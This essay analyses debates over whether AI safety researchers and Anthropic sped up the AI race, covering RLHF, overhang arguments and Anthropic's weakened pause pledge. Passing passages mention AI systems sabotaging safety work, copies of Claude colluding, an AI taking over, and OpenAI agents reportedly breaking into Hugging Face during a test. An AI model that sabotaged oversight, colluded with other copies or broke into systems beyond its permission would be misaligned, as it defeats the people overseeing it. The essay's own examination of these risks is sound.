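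Ngo answers that people should assume they are choosing on behalf of many others, because others copy them, learn from them what is acceptable, or reason similarly and so reach the same decision. He compares people who argue that their own effect is small to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but expects to sell before it bursts. Both have to predict people whose decisions are linked to their own, which is difficult, and everyone who thinks they can do it makes the bubble bigger. He has promised another post on the "someone else will do it" mindset, which he thinks distorts many decisions in the field.

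In the example, if A follows Ngo's rule, it should consider thirty months rather than three. That is right only if B and C would also stop. Scott Alexander, who attacked the plan for OpenAI in 2015, has recently argued against a strategy he calls SURA (stop unilaterally and raise awareness). He supports a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. He fears that if the companies and employees who take alignment seriously stop on their own, the race will continue without them and they will lose the best remaining chance of a good outcome.

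In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting a laboratory while raising the alarm obviously works. He and Alexander disagree partly about morality and partly about how many others would follow. The second question is factual, and someone could study it by looking at what colleagues and rivals did after earlier resignations and pauses.

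### A commenter who withdrew his vote

In a 2026 comment, William Kiely responded to the claim that it was as if the AI safety community had created OpenAI. He first voted to disagree, because he thought the claim would be accurate only if Musk had been acting for the community, but he changed his mind after checking the evidence.

Kiely then looked for evidence on that point. He had just read Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and remembered that it presents OpenAI as a sign of progress, which suggested that an important part of the community had approved of it. He therefore removed his vote and called the claim "true enough". He had named the question that would settle the matter, found evidence against his own view and explained why he changed his mind, more clearly than most people in this argument have. But he was quoting the book from memory, and one author's approval two years later doesn't show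 that Musk had been acting for anybody but himself.

Kiely is less careful in the rest of his comment. He says that AI was always going to be important, that a market economy was likely to produce several competing companies, and that new competitors would always have claimed good motives. He concludes that the community's help wasn't necessary and that a company like OpenAI would probably have appeared anyway, "maybe just on a different timeline".

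Kiely's three premises are general and would be equally true whether OpenAI's replacement had arrived in 2016 or 2026. In his closing qualification, he concedes the critics' claim that the timeline changed. To turn his comment into a defence, he would have to say when the other company would have appeared, who would have paid for it and whether it would have aimed at AGI. Altman's 2015 emails make it hard to assume that it would have aimed at AGI, because Altman's project depended on finding a rich backer who already feared what Google might do.

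### Counting benefits the same way

Under Ngo's post, one commenter argued that increasing capabilities may be the most likely path to safety, since the technology won't be un-invented. Another replied that this conclusion requires "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people assume that only they could have brought about the good effects of their work but that the bad effects would have happened anyway. The first commenter called this ungenerous and said that counterfactual accounting cuts both ways. But he supported this only by saying that a safety-minded laboratory has to keep up with the leading companies to have any influence. That may be a reason to build powerful models, but he didn't apply the same accounting to the good and bad effects.

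The test is easiest to apply to a single piece of work, because there is only one replacement and one date. Suppose someone else would have developed RLHF two years after Christiano's team did. Then the team gave AI companies a better product two years earlier, and also let alignment researchers start studying how RLHF goes wrong two years earlier. A year of one may be worth more than a year of the other, but anyone weighing them has to count the same two years for both the benefit and the harm.

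Christiano mostly accepts this. When a reader suggested that his work must have been neutral if others were going to do it anyway, he disagreed and said that work in science and engineering mainly has an effect by making things happen sooner. He said that RLHF was certain to come, and that doing it early was valuable because it let people start on the next step.

He also offered what he considers the best argument against the value of his own work. Most of the methods that were supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar ideas to start giving interesting results with one of its smaller versions, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked on something that suited smaller models. If so, starting early on RLHF helped alignment less than he had hoped, while the companies still got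 the full benefit of it.

To show differential progress, Christiano would still have to compare how much he sped up AI with how much he sped up alignment, and he has estimated only the first. If both are a matter of days, he can't tell from the size of the AI speed-up alone whether the work did more good than harm.

Habryka accused some defenders of RLHF of shifting their argument. He said that before ChatGPT they told him the work might well not happen without them, and that they now treat it as inevitable. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen. Habryka allowed that he might be misremembering the details and suggested going back through their old comments, some of which are public, but neither of them quoted any.

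People also give RLHF more credit than this defence allows. Rob Wiblin, the host who introduces Christiano's lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), presents him as one of the inventors of RLHF and calls it "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible". Christiano isn't responsible for Wiblin's description, but RLHF can't have been that important if imitation would have done nearly as well.

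Replaceability can count heavily against safety work that also improves products, because companies have their own reasons to do it. One commenter under *What just happened?* argues that companies will fix any problem obvious enough to embarrass them, so a safety researcher who fixes it sooner adds little. He thinks researchers should work on the problems that companies don't notice. Another commenter replied that companies can want to fix a problem long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution, so early work may still help.

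Marks, of Anthropic, concedes part of the point. He says applied alignment work often competes for the same people as capabilities work, so a company can move researchers who don't care much about safety onto it. He therefore thinks it is a less valuable use of a safety-minded person's time than it may seem, though he believes safety researchers should still do some of it for the experience.

Critics can fail the test as easily as defenders. Some argue that Christiano deserves no credit for making models better behaved, because companies would have developed RLHF for commercial reasons, but then blame him for the investment that followed ChatGPT. If companies would have developed it soon, he doesn't deserve most of the blame either. Habryka's $10 billion estimate has a milder version of this problem. It counts everything that followed from ChatGPT without subtracting what a later chatbot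 would have attracted. Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term".

It can be fair to treat the work that sped up the race differently from the work meant to justify it, if different people would have done each. A company that wanted a better chatbot had good reason to develop RLHF and little reason to develop debate or iterated amplification. So the safety researchers may have been easy to replace in the first kind of work and hard to replace in the second. This is the best version of the defence, but it depends on their having done the second kind, and by Ngo's account very little of it happened at OpenAI.

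## Testing the reply that the benefits outweighed the speed-up

Many defenders accept that the AI safety community brought AI forward somewhat, but argue that the benefits outweighed this. Some say that early progress used up an overhang, which prevented a dangerous jump later. Others say that the community steered the field towards language models, which they think are safer than other kinds of AI, or that it put people who take the danger seriously in charge of the leading companies. The broadest claim is that, at each level of capability AI reaches, alignment is further along than it would have been without the community. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

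### Using up an overhang

Christiano's version of the overhang argument is mainly about money. In his 2023 defence of RLHF, he wrote that avoiding the method would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, slowing progress at first but causing "faster and more abrupt change later" when they noticed their mistake. He added that he would much rather world-transforming AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. Suppose companies would never pay more than $100 billion for one training run. If they are already spending $10 billion when AI becomes dangerous, they can quickly scale up another tenfold, whereas if they are spending $1 billion, they can scale up a hundredfold.

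In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls Altman making a version of this argument in 2022 or 2023, both in person and in a blog post. Altman argued that faster progress on algorithms would help reduce a compute overhang, because AGI would arrive before the world had built up a huge stock of chips for it to use.

Early spending on chips therefore helps in Christiano's version and hurts in Altman's. Someone who uses both versions can defend almost any investment, so it matters which one they are relying on.

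A made-up example shows when Altman's version of the reply holds. Suppose the amount of AI hardware doubles every two years whatever anyone does, and AI would have become dangerous in 2032. Safety-minded researchers improve the software, so it becomes dangerous in 2030 instead, when there is half as much hardware. If progress then depends on how many experiments companies can run, a dangerous stage that would have lasted six months lasts twelve. The speed-up therefore removes two years before the dangerous stage and adds six months to it. That helps only if a month during the dangerous stage is worth more than four months before it. Defenders think it could be, because researchers would have nearly dangerous systems to study and politicians would have something concrete to react to.

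The bargain also depends on companies not getting chips faster than they otherwise would have. If the early progress attracts so much investment that they own twice as many chips in 2030, the dangerous stage still lasts six months, and the two years are lost.

Ngo's simplest objection is that things take time, so doing them earlier lets people do more later. A commenter pointed out that this misses the argument. Defenders agree that AI will be further ahead on any given date, and claim only that it will advance more slowly after reaching a given level.

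Ngo is more persuasive when he says that people chose whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up and assumed, often without saying so, that something else would hold progress back later. If people find reasons to remove every limit, nothing will be left to slow progress at the end. Different people have used overhangs to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of what models can do. Others in AI safety have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and Ngo has talked to several people considering a Europe-wide AI project.

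Ngo thinks the most plausible limit for defenders to fall back on was the difficulty of making more hardware. That limit looks much weaker now that five technology companies invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Investors are also paying to remove it, as Aschenbrenner's fund did with its bet on chip production. One commenter thinks chip-makers are already at capacity with current technology, so more money wouldn't produce more chips soon. If that's right, the limit may still hold for a while.

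Altman undermined his own version of the argument. Ngo later heard that he planned to raise enormous amounts of money to build new chip factories, which would enlarge the stock of chips that his argument was meant to keep small. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman might have changed his mind, but a reversal that large needed an explanation, and Ngo doesn't report one. Another commenter, who worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, recalls calling what seems to be the same argument a terrible idea at the time, and saying "I told you so" when OpenAI's investment in chips came to light.

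The possibility of a software-only singularity raises a different problem. In this scenario, AI systems become good enough at AI research to repeatedly improve their own software, and so advance very quickly without any more chips. Ngo names the researchers Tom Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt among those who take it seriously, and says that Christiano does too in talks and writing that aren't public. Ngo doesn't expect it himself, but he argues that if these people are right, everyone who sped up AI to reduce the hardware overhang was pulling the world directly towards the singularity.

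That goes too far. One commenter replied that AI researchers made of software still need chips to run on, so a software-only singularity would also go more slowly with fewer chips. Another commenter accepted this but thought the timing had still turned out about as badly as possible, because they expected the singularity to begin while companies are adding hardware faster than ever, before anybody has used up the overhang. The first commenter could still say that a later singularity would have had even more hardware behind it. That depends on whether the boom in chip-buying would have happened on the same date without the early progress or would also have come later.

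Some former supporters have given up on the overhang argument. One commenter who had found it extremely convincing now sees recent events as reasonable evidence against it, and doubts that delaying the language model boom by four years would have made later progress much faster. Sam Marks, the Anthropic team leader who defends alignment research against Ngo, says the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credits Ngo's point about software.

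The argument's remaining defenders are more open to evidence than Ngo suggests when he calls it unfalsifiable. The commenter who corrected him agreed that impressive AI could undermine the argument by attracting more investment in hardware. Another defender thinks an arms race would have set off a hardware boom whenever it began, that a later boom would have been steeper, and that only MIRI and a few friends would have used the extra years to think about alignment. This defender would like to see numbers and says some would reverse the conclusion. But nobody in the discussion could name a thorough written version of the argument beyond Bostrom's book and Christiano's posts.

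Defenders also have to use the same estimate of the speed-up when judging its benefits and its harms. Anyone who relies on Christiano's estimate that the extra investment ChatGPT attracted brought AGI one to two weeks closer can't also claim that the same investment used up a large overhang.

### Language models as a safer kind of AI

People at DeepMind gave this reason when the company turned to language models. Whether or not they were sincere, they may have been right, and Marks thinks they were. He points out that today's models produce a rough account of their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can easily monitor. They are also useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as working out what went wrong when another AI misbehaved. He can imagine AI that was very good at making money but useless for this work. Many people also think that today's models behave fairly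 well mainly because of "persona selection". On this view, a model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and its developers then train it to settle on a decent one.

Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than he expected. But he thinks people mostly got lucky, and he distrusts anyone who takes a good result as proof of a good strategy. He also worries that copies of Claude may find it easier to cooperate with one another because they share a strong persona. If they went wrong, they might all go wrong together, and people would find it harder to notice.

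Even if Marks is right about language models, speeding them up reduced the danger only if a worse kind of AI would otherwise have led to AGI first. DeepMind's main alternative was to train agents in virtual worlds, and Ngo doesn't think anything came of Gaia, its most ambitious attempt. Replacing a dangerous approach that wasn't working with a safer one that was could easily have brought the danger closer. Someone might eventually have made training agents this way work with far more computing power, but a defender who says this is making an overhang argument again and needs to say roughly when it would have happened.

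This version would be weaker if language models lost their advantages as developers made them more capable. For example, developers could train models so hard with reinforcement learning that what the models write no longer matches what drives their behaviour. The early lead of language models would then have made a few years safer but brought the same problem sooner. Marks partly accepts this, since he lists readable reasoning as something the world might not have had. He doesn't say whether losing it would change his view of the decision to push language models forward.

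### Worried people in charge

One commenter under *What just happened?* argues that the people who build AI had better care about the risk of extinction, and that if everyone who fears it quits, the people who remain won't. The argument rests on the commenter's stated beliefs that success at alignment depends heavily on how careful the builders are and that nobody is likely to stop AI from being built. The commenter also admits worrying that cheering on people who join the companies might contribute, in a tiny way, to "a fatal lack of care".

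People who once expected AGI to come from the finance industry, or from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook, sometimes see the rise of DeepMind and OpenAI as a clear win. But Google bought DeepMind, and Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's growth.

Ngo asks how to tell whose concern about the risk reliably affects their decisions. He thinks the community has relied far too much on people saying the right words as evidence of this. He gives more weight to standing up to the powerful when few others do, and counts Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration among the few clear examples.

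DeepMind's history suggests that a company can downplay the risks of AGI even when a founder worries about them. Legg had given talks warning about AGI before he co-founded DeepMind, but by the time Ngo joined in 2018, Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Someone who began working in DeepMind's communications and policy department that year remembers the company guiding researchers to answer questions about extinction by saying that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". Changing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. According to this person, the resistance came from middle managers rather than the top, and things improved as the subject became respectable and as Irving and others interested in safety joined. Safety-minded people did make a difference at DeepMind, but part of that difference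 was undoing a policy that had developed under a founder who shared their fears.

Marks is skeptical of this version of the reply, even though he works at Anthropic. He thinks safety-minded people currently have a weak case for joining a company to gain political leverage over it, and that employees will lose influence quickly as AI takes over more of the research. He has found Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments, but he says so many of its capabilities staff already care about safety that one more such person adds little. He also thinks speeding up one's favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world.

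To test the claim about leaders, someone would have to compare how worried leaders and other leaders in similar positions acted when caution had a serious downside. If both groups chose alike, the benefit of having worried leaders would be small. Nobody in the discussion offers to accept that result. The commenter who wants worried people at the companies comes closest, because evidence that the builders' care makes little difference would refute one of the commenter's two stated beliefs.

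The view that influence for careful people is worth a faster race also implies, oddly, that Anthropic's most careful decision may have been a mistake. Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. Another commenter thinks that if Anthropic had released it, his grandmother would probably be using Claude now, and politicians would listen more to Anthropic and less to OpenAI.

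### Marks's defence of alignment research

Marks also gives the fullest recent defence of the claim that alignment is further along than it would have been. According to *Sam Marks*, a profile by MATS, which trains alignment researchers, his scalable oversight team is called the Cognitive Oversight team and works on honesty, auditing models for alignment and improving oversight.

Marks begins with an argument that he should change careers. He follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, so if they made things worse, he should stop. He accepts that he would have made Christiano's choices, and he refuses to argue that this time is different. The argument then depends on whether Christiano and Leike did make things worse, and he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did.

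He concedes that many of Ngo's examples of alignment research that raised the commercial value of AI, and so sped up investment, seem right. He also agrees that plenty of luck was involved. He points out a bias that Ngo hadn't mentioned, which is that people can see the results of acting more easily than the results of holding back, so those who acted tend to look better in hindsight.

His case for the benefits starts with his view that current AI systems could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't because they refrain from it. He then describes how safety work today could protect people from stronger systems later. In his scenario, developers build AI in generations. Each generation must not take over the world, and it must help people make the next one safe, which requires it to be good enough at the work and not sabotage it. If this plan has any chance of succeeding, he says, small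 improvements to the current generation matter a lot, because people will depend on it to prepare the next one.

Ngo replies that a company following the plan couldn't reliably tell how close a takeover was, so it could believe the plan was working until it failed. He would prefer a stricter rule, that an AI must not gain more power for itself than people gain by using it. He compares the situation to that of a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only because Indians were divided. Marks's conditions do offer a warning before a takeover, since an AI that sabotaged safety work would break one of them, but only if people can catch it.

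Marks and Ngo disagree most about whether anyone can measure the benefits. Marks asks for a careful account of the good that alignment research did, to set against the harm. Ngo doesn't think anyone can reliably judge the counterfactuals this would require. He is mainly interested in how much people rationalised, and he compares them to Europeans before the First World War who each had a sensible reason to arm. Marks answers that the comparison fits people who want one side to win better than it fits medics, or engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians while knowing that this also makes their army more effective.

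Ngo liked the comparison to weapons engineers and extended it. In Ngo's version, people in 1905 who fear a great war talk about it so much that governments set up new weapons departments, and some of these people then go to work there. Their weapons are so accurate that hundreds of billions of dollars pour into the industry. Everyone who cares about peace now works on aiming, and nobody can tell who is sincere and who is making excuses. The story vividly shows how a movement can lose its way, but it assumes that the engineers caused the investment. If they didn't, their work might still have saved civilians.

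Marks tests his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI company to know about his research. If so, he probably isn't doing it to help Anthropic win. He then reports evidence against himself, which few people in this argument do. He has been publishing less, and he says this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is routine, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to fight colleagues who care more about the commercial race.

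He doesn't offer a comparable test of how far alignment has advanced. Ngo doubts that Anthropic can reliably tell whether, or how, its current models deceive it. One commenter disagreed, citing a report in which Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model as it wrote malicious code and saw a signal associated with concealed or deceptive actions. Another offered to bet $90 against $10 that in thirty years experts will agree that no technique of this era came close to tracking deception reliably. The only person who took up the offer wanted the same side. This shows little beyond what those commenters believe, but the terms of such a bet set out in advance what would count against the claim that alignment is well along.

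### What to compare it with

Whether alignment is ahead or behind can depend on which imaginary world it is compared with. Two commenters, whom Ngo calls Lukas and Tom, argued about which world to use.

Lukas said that if Ngo thinks the community did enough harm to discredit its approach, he has to say how much. The people Ngo criticises think that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but that benefits can outweigh it. Tom answered that some of them had made a narrower promise, to advance alignment more than capabilities. He said they should lose some credibility if they mostly advanced capabilities and then began to say that getting worried people into power made up for it.

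Tom compares the present with a world in which everybody in AI safety refused to do capabilities work. He expects alignment would be better there at today's level of capability, because most of Anthropic's safety-minded staff would be doing alignment research, whereas 90 per cent of them now work on capabilities. There could also have been many more independent groups like METR.

Lukas thinks this is the wrong comparison for Ngo's charge, because "pessimization" suggests that people left things worse than if they had done nothing. He grants that alignment would be further along if everyone had worked on nothing else. But animal welfare would also be going better if every effective altruist had refused to work on AI and other long-term problems, and nobody would say that effective altruists had made animals worse off. Lukas compares the present with a world without an AI safety community,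 and he thinks the comparison favors the community.

Tom and Lukas then came closer to agreement. Tom agreed that the community as a whole hadn't made alignment worse than it would have been otherwise. Lukas agreed that the charge might be true of Anthropic's founders, who have plausibly advanced capabilities more than alignment so far, especially if the company drew people away from safety research. They still differed over whether the aim had changed. Tom sees the growing emphasis on giving power to the right people as a warning sign. Lukas isn't sure how new it is, because MIRI had long discussed how a small group might use powerful AI to make the world safe.

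A world without the community is a fair comparison for judging whether the community did net damage to alignment, but the standard is very easy to meet. Suppose the rest of the field does 100 units of capabilities work for every 5 units of alignment work. A group that adds one unit of alignment work raises the ratio of alignment to capabilities as long as it adds fewer than 20 units of capabilities work. It could speed up the field by nearly a fifth and still truthfully say that alignment was further along at each level of capabilities. Another commenter made a milder claim, that even one unit of capabilities for each unit of safety would improve on the status quo. Someone replied that nobody knows how to measure a unit of either, especially before doing the research.

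Tom's comparison is a harder test and the right one for judging whether people chose well, but it depends on whether his alternative was realistic. Some of the staff who joined Anthropic might never have gone to a small non-profit, and donors might not have funded dozens of small non-profits.

### Whether solving problems early buys time

Raemon, a longtime LessWrong contributor, argues that much alignment research gains no time even if it succeeds, because companies will fix embarrassing faults anyway. Sooner or later something goes badly wrong, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Executives and politicians then take notice, and researchers have a real case to study. If safety researchers solve the visible problems in advance, the companies reach that moment sooner and have about as much time after it as they would have had anyway.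 People lose the years beforehand, which they could have spent on problems that are hard to see and that no company will pay to solve.

Raemon accepts that most work on the hidden problems would probably come to nothing, but thinks that even a map of dead ends would be useful when the crisis came. Raemon's starting assumption is that commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless" unless somebody makes a specific argument otherwise, such as one about overhangs, company culture or government policy.

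The best reply is that Raemon has merged two thresholds. A company will start work on a problem long before the world would pause for it. Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes lies. The company will reduce the lying until customers stop complaining, then carry on building the next model. That model would have been better if safety researchers had solved the problem properly in advance, and if they hadn't, no pause would have given them time to catch up.

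The commenter who made this reply accepted that safety researchers who work on visible problems contribute less than it seems. The commenter thinks most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do far more good at an independent or government body that tests AI, where they could make hidden problems visible.

Another commenter sided with Raemon. This commenter thinks that when Marks describes how much worse AI could have been without alignment research, he imagines an impossible world in which developers release models just as quickly without ever aligning them. The commenter argues that selling a model that misbehaves too badly invites lawsuits and regulation, so aligning the current model is one of the main things that lets developers release it and start on the next. On this view, the research that made models behave better also led developers to build later models sooner.

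Raemon's argument therefore works best for faults that would have kept a product off the market, and worst for faults that a company would have partly fixed and shipped. RLHF probably dealt with both kinds. It would count against Raemon if companies regularly released models with serious faults that they knew about and safety researchers could have fixed, and against the defenders if companies repeatedly held products back until someone solved such a fault. Nobody in the discussion checked past releases to see which happened more often.

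## Checking whether Anthropic's standard for itself changed

Anthropic's leaders have explained many times, to the public, investors and recruits, how they meant to avoid making the race worse. Those statements and the company's later actions are dated, so anyone can check whether the company kept to what its leaders said, even though the benefits of their work can't be measured exactly against the speed-up.

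Checking whether the standard changed requires the date, exact words, speaker and audience of each statement, along with the next relevant action. The words matter because "we aim not to" is a weaker commitment than "we will not". The speaker matters because a chief executive can commit the company in a way that an engineer speaking casually can't. The audience matters because investors, unlike most listeners, may put money into the company because of a remark. Critics have to follow the same procedure and quote a speaker's caveats along with the promises.

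When a speaker's conduct or wording departs from an earlier statement, it is honest updating if they announce the change, explain it and tie it to something learned since. If nobody mentions the change, it is drift. If they promised to do something and then didn't do it, they broke a promise, however open they are about it. For example, a borrower who writes a frank letter explaining that he has lost his job and won't repay a loan has updated honestly but has still broken his promise.

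### From leaving OpenAI to releasing Claude

Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that, before they left OpenAI, Amodei and others complained about Altman to individual board members. They said he had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting people who disagreed believe they had a say. Anthropic's staff later described the split as a dispute about safety. Hao accepts this account but thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. One person who left told her that the cost of training leading models would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a rival company was "on a clock".

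The founders were therefore thinking about scale before Anthropic existed, and their 2021 launch announcement openly invited people to help "combine safety research with scaling ML models". Anthropic's large models don't by themselves show that its standard changed, because the limit its leaders set early on was about being in front. They said the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than anyone else's, and should do its safety work on models fairly close to the best available.

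Anthropic's first paper, in late 2021, was about a general language assistant. The researchers built the assistant so that they would have something to make helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that they weren't trying to improve one that people already used. In the paper, they argued that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that large language models had removed the old excuse that no capable general AI existed to study. A second paper, on training an assistant with RLHF, closely resembled OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow.

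Ngo finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as alignment work. But the papers fit what the founders had said they would do, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic's standard changed. They are better evidence of how much work Anthropic counted as alignment research, which affects how much weight to give its next statement.

That statement was *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on 8 March 2023. It sorted the company's research into three areas: capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Anthropic generally didn't publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". "Alignment capabilities" research looks for ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work. Anthropic classed RLHF as "alignment capabilities" research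 and admitted that such methods are often economically valuable.

The rule against publishing capabilities research therefore covered less than it seemed to. If a method made a chatbot more honest and also much easier to sell, Anthropic could publish it without breaking the rule. The company was open about this and argued that later safety methods depended on RLHF, and that other developers might invest more in alignment once they saw that it made models more valuable.

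One of those later methods was Constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges a model's answers against written principles, so people have to judge fewer. Anthropic listed it as safety work, but elsewhere in the same document gave it as an early example of the feedback loops that could make AI progress "especially swift". Anthropic didn't weigh the safety benefit against the possible speedup.

Anthropic also explained why it had not released its chatbot earlier. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is honest updating, since Anthropic announced the change and justified it by something that had happened in the meantime. Readers could also infer that Anthropic would hold back a model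 well ahead of what the public could already use, but the company wrote only that it aimed "to be thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities.

### What Amodei told investors

Several people say that Amodei went further in private. Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded OpenAI, invested in Anthropic's first round and came away believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern, who spoke with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only its second-best ones and wait for someone else to go first. Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that invested $500 million in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression as Moskovitz.

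Three people came away from Amodei with the same impression, so he probably said something like it. His exact words are less certain. Gwern wrote his account after people had begun arguing publicly about Moskovitz's belief, which may have coloured Gwern's memory, and none of the accounts quotes a written promise. Some Anthropic employees later said it was "never an explicit commitment", though it might have been a priority for a time. They may be right about company policy, but that doesn't settle what Amodei told an investor.

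A LessWrong writer listed six possible explanations: the listeners read too much into what Amodei said, or he spoke carelessly, changed his mind, chose vague words to reassure people, lied, or deceived himself. The writer argued that even carelessness would be serious in someone raising huge sums to build a technology he considered dangerous, and that several of the explanations are reasons to be wary of his other reassurances.

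In April 2023, a month after *Core views*, TechCrunch described Anthropic's pitch to investors. The company planned to build a "frontier model" ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. This is compatible with what Gwern heard, since Anthropic could have built such a model and held back its release. It is harder to reconcile with the early statement that Anthropic shouldn't build models far bigger than anyone else's.

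In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the frontier forward. Critics say that its new models now do so routinely and that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. If they are right, Anthropic's standard for itself drifted. In 2023 the company justified releasing Claude by saying that it was no longer so far ahead. A year later it released a model because it was ahead, without explaining why being ahead was no longer a reason to hold back.

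The evidence for a broken promise is weaker because it depends on private conversations. Emails and notes from the 2021 and 2022 fundraising could settle the matter. Anthropic could also settle part of it by saying whether it ever had such a policy and, if so, when it abandoned the policy.

### The pledge to pause

In *Core views*, Anthropic had promised to make commitments that outsiders could check. It would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put the next set of safeguards in place.

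PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) gives the wording of the original pledge. Two later versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic's words | What they applied to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Any time when scaling outran Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures |
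| May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" | Any such model, unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels |
| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | The safeguards that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |

Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept one list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list of what it thinks every developer should do. It promises to follow the second list only where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In return, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress on them, report on the risks of its models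 every three to six months, and in some circumstances let outside experts review those reports.

Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved much harder than the company expected, politicians had become less willing to regulate AI, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.

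Anthropic learned the first of these from experience. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

The wish not to fall behind reckless competitors was much older than the new policy. Anthropic wrote in that policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and added that this situation "has not yet arisen". METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, had already suggested in 2023 that companies include an escape clause for this case.

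Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, and he is now married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that even in 2023 he thought no company could protect its models from the best-resourced governments if powerful AI came soon. He supported the requirement anyway, partly because he expected companies to object to anything they couldn't achieve and partly because he thought people would eventually "figure something out". So the rewrite was partly a response to new evidence and partly a late acknowledgement of a problem that one of the policy's designers had seen from the start.

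METR's suggested escape clause would also require a company using it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached that point, and so avoided having to make such a statement.

Karnofsky answers that he doesn't think today's systems carry a high risk of catastrophe, so there was no such risk to declare. He also thinks using the clause wouldn't have alarmed anybody, and would have taught other companies that they could drop their commitments whenever those became inconvenient. His first answer is good if he is right about the risk. But he also reports "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to judge that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have forced it to slow down or pause. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. The pressure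 is a strong argument for changing the policy, and also a reason for outsiders to check the judgments the company made under it.

### Whether the pledge was a promise

Karnofsky says Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors didn't make similar commitments, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

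Other people connected to the company did treat a pause as part of the policy. In October 2023 Christiano, who had just become a trustee of Anthropic, wrote that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by "increasing the probability of a pause". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding about the frontier, he says, they replied that the understanding had been vague and that the scaling policy was the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

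One defender replied that the old policy stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic might change the policy was a separate matter. The commenter answered that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Karnofsky was surprised by how few of the people making this complaint could say who had promised what, or what plans anyone had made because of the promise. It is fair to ask for those details, and people who took jobs at Anthropic because of the pledge are best placed to provide them.

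But Anthropic's wording counts against him. In 2025 it called its policy "a public commitment", and a commitment that lasts only until the company changes its mind isn't worth announcing. Strictly, Anthropic openly withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, since nobody in the discussion showed that it had trained a model the old policy would have stopped. But for people who joined or supported the company because of the promise, the effect is much the same as if Anthropic had broken it.

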